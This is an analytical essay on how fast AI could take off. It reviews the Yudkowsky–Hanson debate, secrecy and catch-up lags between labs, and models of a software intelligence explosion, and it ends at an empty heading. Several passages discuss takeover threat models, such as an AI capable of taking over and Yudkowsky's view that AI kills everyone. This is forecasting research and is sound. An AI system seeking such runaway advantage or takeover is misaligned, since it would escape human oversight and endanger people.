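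People also dispute how sudden the progress was. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky still seemed to overestimate how big a jump the original AlphaGo was. He asked whether neural networks had noticeably changed the long-run graph of chess programs' strength. AlphaGo's most famous win also didn't surprise everyone. The day before its 2016 match with the champion Lee Sedol, forecasters on two prediction sites gave it about a 65% chance of winning, though they already knew that it had beaten a weaker professional.

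AlphaGo Zero is better evidence for simple architecture than for a secret insight. Yudkowsky suggested that other groups couldn't easily match it because Google had special chips, or because DeepMind had unusual skill in making existing ideas work, and neither of these is a new deep idea about minds. The program also couldn't use its ability at Go to design a better program, so it provides no evidence about whether one insight would lead to the next.

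### A new kind of AI that needs little computation

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects something close to a single insight to cause a takeoff. Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent. He expects a more brain-like design to replace them. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about a hundred million repeating units and, he believes, more or less one learning method. Humans used that method to learn to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which they had evolved to do. Nobody yet knows how the cortex works, so at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

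Byrnes guesses that someone could train a human-level AI of this kind on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed for the same performance, and a thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. Byrnes expects at least that much from one change of design, since the new system would also do things that the 2022 models couldn't.

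Byrnes doesn't think a long chain of further insights would have to follow. Once the new design did anything impressive, he would expect superintelligence within two years, after at most about thirty person-years of further work. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how LLMs might lead to superintelligence, has the same progress taking millions of person-years of research. The AI could improve by getting more artificial neurons, running faster, and making copies that share what they learn. Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky about the importance of self-improvement, arguing that the decisive step has already happened by the time an AI is excellent at AI research.

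One objection is that with billions of dollars at stake, somebody would have found such a design already. Byrnes replies that simple, valuable ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, like wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He points out that a proof can be hard to find without being complicated. But he concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money.

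Another objection is that progress would be gradual, because developers could use speed, scale and copying to make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reached human level. Byrnes answers that something would still have to hold the AI back after its first impressive results, and he can't see what it would be. I don't find this very convincing, because it is hard to foresee the bottlenecks of a design that nobody has invented. He also says that if researchers got stuck, they could borrow the brain's "little tricks" from 100,000 neuroscience papers. But if they needed many of those tricks, the simple core would be only part of the solution.

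The cortex shows that a much more efficient design is possible. Byrnes's estimates of thirty person-years and two years have much weaker support. In July 2026 he added that the long series of efficiency improvements in LLMs comes from their reliance on data and computation, and so wouldn't apply to brain-like AI. If he's right, the history of LLM efficiency can neither refute his view nor support his estimates.

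### From ten insights to "zero to two"

In 2021 Yudkowsky said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity an AI needs before it starts to generalise, and by how fast such systems improve with more computing power. He thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He also concluded that scaling alone might take AI to human level or somewhat beyond, so the world could have such systems for a while before any takeoff began. This makes his old scenario less abrupt.

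It is debatable whether this counts as a win over Hanson. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project Hanson admired, in which people have entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand since the 1980s. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that the most advanced AI systems need nothing from it. But LLMs take in an immense amount of human knowledge by training on text, and much of their improvement came from buying more chips. A small team in a basement can't easily do the same, however good its ideas.

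In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence would arrive after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. His earlier estimate of ten was for building a human-level AI and used Pearl's work as its unit, so the new guess isn't just that estimate minus the breakthroughs made since. If two breakthroughs had to supply a millionfold gain by themselves, each would have to supply a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings. They could be much smaller if more computation supplied most of the gain, or if the last one completed a set, as in the example of the twenty insights.

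Superintelligence could arrive more suddenly if it requires one more breakthrough than if it requires none. Existing methods might be enough to reach it through larger and better-trained models, each somewhat more capable than the last. But if one breakthrough remains, the first system to include it could start with the missing ability plus all the knowledge and speed that AI already has.

Even then, the breakthrough might not come all at once. The transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper, is built around attention, which earlier systems had already used in combination with other parts. OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning models by November 2023, many months before it released one. If the last breakthrough also starts as a crude prototype, its developers will need some time to improve it before it is worth close to ten doublings, and their rivals may have time to find it too.

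## The case that powerful insights are rare and soon shared

Hanson doubts that one project could outgrow the world, because he thinks that powerful insights into how to build a mind are rare and that useful discoveries soon spread.

### Hanson's five reasons

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson gave five reasons for thinking that powerful insights are rare. The broadest draws on research on innovation, which finds that most value comes from many small improvements. His example in *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* is the locomotive, which became faster and more efficient in many small steps. Ideas that help with a wide range of tasks are rarer, and they usually need many small supporting ideas before they work. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it would be an extreme case of such an idea.

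Yudkowsky expected small steps too, but only after an early period of very large insights. He also pointed out that Hanson had to show both that a mind needs a lot of content and that there is no "master trick" for producing it. Science looked to him like such a trick, because chemists and biologists learned very different things with the same experimental method. Hanson answered that science needed enough people in contact with one another, but no change to anyone's brain.

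Hanson's second reason came from the three largest accelerations of growth so far, which were the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. He argued that each made the number of people the world could support grow faster, without immediately raising that number much. This suggested to him that the main change was in how well innovations spread. Chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans had, but latecomers to farming and industry still gained a great deal. Rival AI laboratories are more like the latecomers, because they can rebuild their machines around somebody else's idea. But there are only three cases, and in 2013 Hanson himself called this sort of evidence useful but weak.

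Hanson's third reason was that older AI researchers had told him new architectures mostly rearrange old ones. He had worked in AI for nine years, until about 1994, and had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. The transformer partly fits this pattern because it made new use of an existing part, but it also shows that a rearrangement can matter a lot.

Fourth, Hanson cited Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. Yudkowsky respected its design more than that of any other AI system. Eurisko improved for a while and then slowed down. Lenat thought that a system can learn faster the more knowledge it has, and he concluded that Eurisko had too little. He started Cyc to supply the missing knowledge by hand, but in 2011 Cyc was still learning slowly. Yudkowsky said that it was supposed to "go foom" and hadn't at all, and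 Hanson replied that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough.

That reply makes Hanson's view hard to test, but large language models have since provided a better test. With a fairly simple design, they acquired far more content than Cyc holds by learning to predict text. Lenat may well have been right that Eurisko knew too little, but he was wrong about the remedy. This is awkward for Hanson because learning from text looks a lot like a master trick for producing content.

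His fifth reason has held up much better. He said that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. The deep-learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that could be unusually large because it ran on graphics chips. The computation used in the largest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020, for a total of roughly sixteen doublings. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the day, and perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind as capable as a human's. Someone who believed this would not have expected AI companies to need so many chips.

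### A better city in the desert

In the live debate, Hanson argued by comparison with cities. New York has badly placed roads and subways, he said, but he predicted that few people would move to a new city built in the desert with a much better layout. A city's layout matters, but most of its value comes from the many people there who do many specific things.

Hanson had made the same argument at more length in *Is The City-ularity Near?* on Overcoming Bias, citing an estimate that the land around New York, excluding buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002. The Earth has about 72,000 other areas of that size. Anyone with a deep theory of cities could turn one of them into a second New York and make trillions of dollars. Nobody expects this to happen, because cities work well by getting many details right, and he thinks minds do too.

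Overcoming Bias readers raised two good objections. First, building a new city means moving millions of tons of material, while a new AI design needs only some computers. Second, a city is worthless until people move there, but an AI doesn't need residents. Hanson replied that an AI design also needs hardware and many people to bring it their problems. That is true of an AI that makes money by selling services, but much less true of one used mainly for AI research.

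The comparison is therefore misleading about how fast a better design could spread. That doesn't answer Hanson's other point, that nobody understands a complicated system well enough to redesign it all at once. Yudkowsky said that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a particular function, than like a city. Hanson answered that nobody can point to where New York's "betterness" is, because it lies in thousands of little things.

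### Thousands of modules

In 2014 Hanson turned this into a more precise argument on Overcoming Bias, in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defined intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, parts that each do a particular job. To become much better across the whole range, it would need better versions of thousands of modules, which he thought was too much for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets.

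Suppose a system runs a thousand modules one after another, and each does an equal share of the work. Doubling the speed of one module makes the whole system only about 0.05% faster. To double the system's speed by improving every module equally, a project has to double the speed of all thousand. An insight that doubles overall effectiveness would therefore have to improve nearly everything the system does.

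Hanson's picture can also explain why people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that intelligence has a common core. Suppose the mind has a hundred modules whose quality varies independently from person to person, and each task uses a random fifty of them. Any two tasks will then share about 25 modules, so performance on them will have a correlation of about 0.5, even if no single module is responsible for general intelligence.

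Hanson illustrated the argument by imagining somebody in the year 1000 who knows that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square, but industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson concluded that there is "no one place" to improve intelligence.

Modern AI has shown that this claim is too strong. A language model's abilities in law, chemistry and French come from the same training process, so a better process can improve all of them. Its abilities may be as numerous as Hanson's modules, but developers don't have to build them one by one. The difficulty he describes could still arise if a better training process requires hundreds of small improvements to data, software and hardware.

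A reader of the 2014 post objected that a simple idea can reorganise parts that already exist. Malcolm McLean, for instance, changed world trade by treating the shipping container, rather than the goods inside it, as the unit of transport. But one firm could hardly have kept that idea to itself, since anyone who saw the container could copy it.

After AlphaGo's success, Hanson explained on Overcoming Bias why one program's sudden progress hadn't changed his mind. He argued that a small, secretive team can make a big advance in a single product, and a Go program is about as narrow as a typical product. Human-level AI would have a range of abilities more like a nation's. Nations grow more steadily than firms because no single innovation makes much difference to them, and a nation that stopped sharing with others would badly hurt itself. He asked his opponents for a dataset of software projects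 in which AI advances were unusually large and general.

One reader offered a small piece of evidence from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35 each, and the rest added less. Even an 80-point gain is only two-thirds of a doubling in the odds of winning.

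### Why one more insight would not be enough

Hanson's argument allows that large insights may remain. During the live debate he granted that one might have made human culture possible. One more would probably improve AI worldwide, because rivals would copy it before the project that found it could take over. Only a series of insights, or one of extraordinary power, would let a project stay ahead of rivals who copy its work.

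A project that works alone also loses access to other teams' improvements. Suppose that a hundred equal teams each find one improvement of 1% a year, and that the gains multiply. One team has an insight that makes its system twice as good and lets it find two improvements a year. If it cuts itself off while the other 99 teams share their improvements with each other, they will catch up in under nine months. To keep its lead, it would have to find 99 improvements a year by itself.

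But a secretive team can read what everyone else publishes. Yudkowsky joked that his own institute would keep its most important insights private and hope that everyone else released theirs. In the example, this team would stay ahead permanently, because it would have everybody's improvements plus its own two a year. But it would need about 35 years to double its lead, and a takeoff would require it to make discoveries much faster than this.

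Hanson thought such one-way secrecy was hard to maintain. Companies move to Silicon Valley and send their staff to conferences even though they know their secrets will leak, because they also learn from other companies' leaks. When Yudkowsky said that a firm could keep its secrets if it spent more money, Hanson asked why firms don't do so. Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency does, and succeeds.

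An audience member pointed out that a single key idea may leak more easily than a vast database of connected knowledge, which is a problem for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. If a few deep ideas matter most, as Yudkowsky argues, an employee could carry them to a rival in a short conversation. Hanson argues that power comes from a mass of detail, and a lead built that way would accumulate slowly but might also be slow to copy.

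In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson combined the two conditions. One team must be the first to find a powerful set of innovations, and must then keep it secret for long enough. In a single paragraph, he gave fifteen arguments against this happening. Muehlhauser (2016), who excerpts the book in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites support him less strongly than his wording suggests.

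### How the predictions turned out

In 2023 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong went through the 700 pages of the collected debate and scored the predictions that later events had tested, five of which seemed fairly clear.

| Question | Scored for | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Cyc still has customers |
| Will AI come before computer models of scanned brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Both men were very unsure of the dates |
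| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Sharing often works only between closely related networks |
| Will better methods for one AI also help others? | Hanson, who said yes | Yudkowsky later softened his view because of chess programs |
| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | Hanson, who said yes | Better methods might have achieved more on old hardware |

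The writer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. The result could range from a tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how much each question counts.

Readers disagreed most about sharing learned content. The writer pointed out that people can combine two image-generating networks by averaging their weights. Others replied that this works only if the networks had the same early training, and that developers mostly train new systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. On computing power, one reader argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips.

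The writer left open whether progress comes from a few big insights. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes, which sounds like Hanson's view. One reader answered that the first system to reach a new level often has many unnecessary parts, and bet that a very simple program would match GPT-4 within two or three years. The number of changes developers make is therefore only an upper limit on the number they needed.

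Another reader suggested that if people still can't agree after the event on who was right, the predictions may have been closer to astrology. That seems too harsh for the question about shared methods, the most important of the five here. By 2023 most of the field was using variations of one published design, so an improvement to it could help almost everyone.

### How much of the lead is secret

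In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how much AI firms gain from methods that their rivals lack. They compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the computation used to train each model. They estimated this computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of words or word fragments in its training data.

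Their statistical model splits each score into parts for training computation, the period when the model came out, the firm that built it, and whatever is left over for the individual model. The period part captures progress that all developers share. The firm part captures the firm's "secret sauce", which includes private methods but also better data, good engineering and help from larger "teacher" models.

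To add the parts together, they used log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer after a correction for guessing. Ten times as much computation raises the log-odds by 0.79. With the same computation, models from the last period scored 0.69 higher than those from the first. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying computation by 10 to the power 0.69/0.79, or about 7.5, which is nearly three doublings.

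The same method gives the sources of both the rise in the top score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the fall in the size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score about 15%.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Rise in the top score | Smaller models with a similar score |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The firm's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
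| The individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, from unrounded figures | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The computation used for frontier models grew about 5,000-fold, or more than twelve doublings, which alone could explain all of their improvement. This strongly supports Hanson's point about hardware. The smaller models needed only a fiftieth of the computation, and firms' private advantages contributed about as much to that saving as shared progress did.

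Those private advantages can be large. Microsoft's models used computation about 61 times as efficiently as those of small developers, a lead of almost six doublings. However, a student model's total excludes the computation used by its teacher, so part of a firm's apparent efficiency may come from a larger teacher model. Efficiency also varied within firms. After allowing for the firm and the period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A firm with one powerful secret would presumably use it in all its models, so this variation looks more like the result of many details.

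The study provides little evidence about the firms that matter most for a takeoff. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold, but a rough 95% range based on the reported standard error runs from one-fifth to more than 500 times. Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of the computation behind many closed models. They also left out reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem, and their data end in March 2025.

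Evidence about particular innovations suggests that developers share their insights. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations used in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek had developed itself. That share may be too high, because developers are more likely to cite their own work. But the paper's catalogue covers only models whose developers published their methods, so it can't show how much closed firms keep secret.

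### How soon others catch up

Another way to test the sharing claim is to measure how long the leaders stay ahead. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the strongest closed models are available only through their developers' services. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight model's release a public closed model had first matched its score on a combined index.

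Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 was 95. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

Other measurements give longer delays. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and had earlier estimated three. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares scores on 17 tests, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably a better guide to general ability, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

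Measuring the gap in days rather than points keeps it from shrinking just because the test has a maximum score. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a score has a maximum, a cheap model that keeps improving will eventually score close to an expensive one. Both will approach 100%, even if the expensive model can do much longer tasks or makes a tenth as many mistakes.

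These delays determine how quickly a project would need to find new insights. To complete ten doublings within a lead of 93 days, it would need one about every nine days. With a nine-month lead, it would need one every four weeks. A project with 1% of the world's AI research needs nearly seven private doublings to match everyone else combined, or one every two weeks during a three-month lead. A firm that does a third of the research needs only one. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against a takeoff by a small team than against one by today's largest AI companies.

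A matching score also doesn't prove that anyone copied an insight. The follower may have found a different method, used more computation, or trained its model on the leader's published answers. Training on those answers is possible only because the leader sells access to its model.

### If firms keep their best work inside

The delays above are between public models, and as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a firm used a model internally for six months before releasing it, a public lead of three months would be an actual lead of nine. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected firms to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and 20% expected public release.

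It would matter whether developers kept their methods secret, as well as their models. A developer without access to the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured would have fallen almost three doublings behind its rivals in under two years, even if the rivals had no single deep insight.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models why secrecy has this effect. When everyone can see the best existing solution, anyone can add a small improvement to it. If the leaders hide it, small improvements are no longer enough for outsiders, because they have to overtake something they can't observe. The rarity of big insights would then help the leader. The many small innovations Hanson describes would still be the main source of progress, but they would accumulate inside one firm.

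Hanson answered in 2014 that an isolated project gives up the revenue it needs to grow. That loss is serious when the leading projects' progress depends so heavily on buying computation. But a firm can avoid much of it by selling a weaker model and keeping the best one for its own research, as some of the interviewed researchers suggested.

Selling a model can even add to the firm's private advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. Hanson said in 2011 that a programming language with more users improves faster because more people contribute to it. He was arguing against the idea that an isolated team in a basement could pull ahead, but his reasoning also favours a large firm that keeps its users' feedback to itself.

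Secrets would still leak, and several firms might make the same discovery independently. But one of the main ways secrets leak is through people who change jobs. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would need to understand the methods, and the systems wouldn't leave for a competitor.

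## The case that feedback matters more than the size of each insight

Even if Hanson is right that progress is a mass of small improvements, those improvements could still come faster and faster. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, an audience member asked Hanson whether, if each improvement makes the next one that much easier, a long series of them wouldn't soon look like just one or two.

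Hanson answered that it depends on how many people help improve a thing, and gave the example of programming languages, which improve faster when they have more users. Their hosts at Jane Street used an obscure language, which Hanson called a trade-off. A firm can specialise its tools, but then fewer people help improve them, and a machine alone in a basement would have even less help.

His answer is about who gets ahead and leaves open whether progress as a whole would speed up. That depends on whether AI, as it improves, gets better at research faster than further improvements get harder to find.

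### The returns parameter

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of hardware. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into that software so far. A simple model assumes that, in suitable units,

A = E^r

The exponent r, called the returns parameter, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling effort quadruples efficiency. If r is 0.5, effort must quadruple for efficiency to double.

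For A to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But once AI does all the research, it works at a rate proportional to A, which means twice as fast after each doubling. Compared with the last doubling, the next one therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. Call this ratio q. If the first doubling takes a time T, an endless series of them takes T + Tq + Tq² + …, which adds up to T/(1 − q) if q is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. The total is finite only if r is greater than 1.

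Here is how long ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 3 days | 16 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 3.4 months | 3.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 12 months | 7.2 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 256 years | about 500 years |

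At r = 2, all the doublings after the tenth, however many there were, would take less than three weeks in total. No real system could keep this up, since efficiency must have some limit. At r = 0.5, the AI still improves, but only by the same amount every six months, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

The rows for r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 are on opposite sides of the threshold, yet over ten doublings they differ by less than a factor of two. Whether r is above or below 1 determines what happens in the very long run, but over a thousandfold gain, how far r is from 1 matters more.

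### Why small steps can do the work of large ones

In this calculation, a doubling can come from one insight or from several smaller ones. If m equal steps make up a doubling, each step multiplies efficiency by 2^(1/m) and takes q^(1/m) times as long as the step before. After m steps, the time per step has been multiplied by q, the same factor as when one insight produces the whole doubling. At r = 2, for example, a first doubling of six months could consist of two 41% improvements, the first taking 3.3 months and the second 2.7. Twenty such steps would make up ten doublings and take the same 20 months.

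Small steps even have a slight advantage, for the same reason that interest paid daily is worth more than interest paid once a year. Suppose r is 1 and a doubling takes six months when the AI can't use any of the gain until the end. If it can use its progress immediately, the doubling takes just over four months.

However, small improvements must also take little work. If a 10% improvement took as much work as a doubling, progress would be about seven times slower. Progress depends on how much gain a given amount of research brings and how quickly that gain shrinks as the easy ideas run out.

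This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a takeoff is impossible because most innovations are small.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean accelerating progress from AI improving its own software on a fixed stock of hardware.

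They illustrate it with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half with each doubling, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. In the formula above, r is then about 1.7.

We can estimate r before research is automated, because human researchers also produce doublings. If efficiency doubles every nine months while cumulative research effort doubles every 12.6 months, r is 12.6 divided by 9, or 1.4. That is the central estimate for image recognition, using the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. Forethought collects estimates for several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI.

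| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether logical conditions can all be true | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best use of limited resources | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition figure has a range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even there r could be below 1. The figure for algorithms in general, about 4, is much rougher. It is the typical algorithm family's 28% yearly improvement on large problems divided by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent measurements of software research are rare, which helps explain why the list includes chess and logic programs.

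These figures mostly leave out two kinds of progress. Better training methods combine with other improvements, such as better prompts and faster ways to run a model, and Forethought thinks counting these might as much as double r. New abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, might double it again. The resulting best guess for software research today is 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more hardware for their experiments, while researchers in a purely software-driven explosion would not. They conclude that such an explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way.

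The adjustments to r are about as large as the estimate itself. Multiplying 1.4 by 1.5 for each of the two missing kinds of progress, then halving the result for fixed hardware, gives about 1.6. The starting estimate of 1.4 is also uncertain. It assumes that computation needs halve every nine months, but OpenAI found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. With the same growth in research effort, the slower rate would make r about 0.8, and the same adjustments would bring it to 0.9.

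Research effort is also hard to count. Language models, for example, use residual connections (shortcuts between a network's layers), which became popular through work on image recognition. A count of language researchers misses that work. The omission doesn't bias the estimate of r if the uncounted effort grew at the same rate as the counted effort, but if it grew faster, the estimate is too high.

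The formula might be wrong. Eth and Davidson defend it partly by comparison with solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell for several decades by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. They concede that most of their evidence for the formula is speculative or indirect. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts disagree wildly about whether the feedback would be explosive, which isn't surprising when so much is left to judgement.

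### The speed at the start

The value of r shows how the pace changes but not the initial pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore also models how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over and how far software is from its limits.

In their earlier work, Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months. They expect that a developer with enough hardware to train a leading model will soon be able to run millions of copies of it. Doublings might then take only a month or two. But the first AI that can do all the research might be very inefficient. If it needed thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

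If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, they take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Forethought calls the second case a fizzle, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in ten months. That is very roughly equal to a year of recent progress from software and hardware combined, and it would start from systems that can already do all the work of AI research.

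A faster start shortens the times even in the rows near the threshold. Ten doublings would take 14 or 15 months at r = 0.9 and about eight months at r = 1.1. A process that eventually becomes slow could therefore still produce a takeoff before then.

Greenblatt and Mallen, who study the risks of advanced AI, define a software-only singularity as faster-than-exponential growth driven by AI labour on a fixed amount of computing power. But they often prefer to ask whether a leading developer could build AI capable of taking over before using AI to expand the production of computing power more than tenfold. That would take a limited number of doublings, so growth wouldn't have to keep accelerating forever.

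Without intervention, exactly steady exponential growth (r = 1) would be a remarkable coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might still keep progress close to that path by slowing research when progress seems too fast and easing the restrictions when it seems too slow. Governments did something like this with COVID lockdowns.

### Ord's analysis of explosive growth

In the model above, efficiency reaches infinity on a definite date if r > 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that this result depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

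Economists often write the growth of AI capability as

dA/dt = kA^p

where p says how strongly present ability affects the rate of progress. (Ord calls this exponent r, but it is a different quantity from the returns parameter. In the model above, p = 2 − 1/r, though both have their threshold at 1.) In this family of equations, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity in a finite time. Other equations behave differently. If the rate of progress is A log A, capability grows as an exponential of an exponential. It overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite on every date.

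Ord suggests this might happen if A were the number of AI researchers and the logarithm represented a mild benefit that each gets from having more colleagues. Even a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would upset the balance, so he thinks this case is unlikely. His second objection, that real feedback takes time, matters much more.

When a microphone picks up the loudspeaker it feeds, the sound has to cross the room before it is amplified again. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises about every tenth of a second. AI research also moves in rounds, in which a team or an AI designs a better system, trains it, and uses it to design the next. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. It could be decades for a new way of making chips, months for a new training run, and seconds for a change to the software around an existing model.

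If there is a shortest possible generation time, only finitely many generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity by that date, however strong the feedback. Even if generation times shrink towards zero, they may not shrink fast enough. If the first generation takes a year, the second takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year, and so on, the total time for infinitely many generations is infinite. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years.

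This distinction may matter less than it seems for someone worried about a takeoff, because the slower sequence still goes through about 12,000 generations in ten years. Ord himself points out that research at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of progress every year, even without further acceleration.

The generation time also makes the size of improvements matter again. Suppose each generation takes at least a month. Ten doublings then take at least six years if each generation improves the AI by 10%, ten months if each doubles it, and about three months if each improves it tenfold. A project can partly avoid this problem by putting many small insights into the same new model. Seven 10% improvements that multiply would nearly double the AI's capability in one generation. Small insights are enough if researchers can find them in parallel and combine them, but not if researchers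 have to train a model with each one before they can find the next.

Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and eventually it levels off.

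Ord also warns against reading too much into a short record. If a measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, it grows roughly as e^(0.05t²). That is finite at every time t, although the early growth looks as if it is heading for infinity. Slow growth today also doesn't rule out an explosion later. Measurements of r above 1 are evidence that feedback will accelerate progress, but Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 includes values on both sides of 1, and small errors near 1 can reverse the forecast. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

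Even a real rise to infinity might be less dramatic than it sounds. If a system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its percentage of correct answers has only risen from very high to 100%.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano's forecast doesn't depend on a decisive insight either. In the essay he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the 3% he takes as normal. He rejects a sudden takeoff, in which growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% a year without first passing through a period of growth around 30%.

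This scenario, often called a slow takeoff, would be faster than anything in economic history. Christiano expects slightly weaker AI to transform the world first, so he thinks the most powerful systems will appear when "crazy stuff is already happening".

The returns model gives him some support. However large r is, the ratio q never falls below one half, so the pace of research can at most double from one doubling to the next. A doubling that takes a month must follow one that took less than two months. Feedback alone therefore can't cut the doubling time from years to days in one step, although the start of an automated takeoff might still be abrupt if AI took over research suddenly. The warning could also be short. At r = 2, with a first doubling of six months, the last five of ten doublings take three months in total.

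Yudkowsky replied that he expects world output to keep growing by about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. AI might learn to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design is no longer what delays vaccines. It might be able to drive cars but not to persuade officials to allow driverless cars on the roads. This is a strong objection to using world output as the warning sign. It is weaker against the idea that AI research will speed up gradually, because a laboratory can let a model write its code without persuading a regulator or the public.

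### Whether one innovation could cross a critical point

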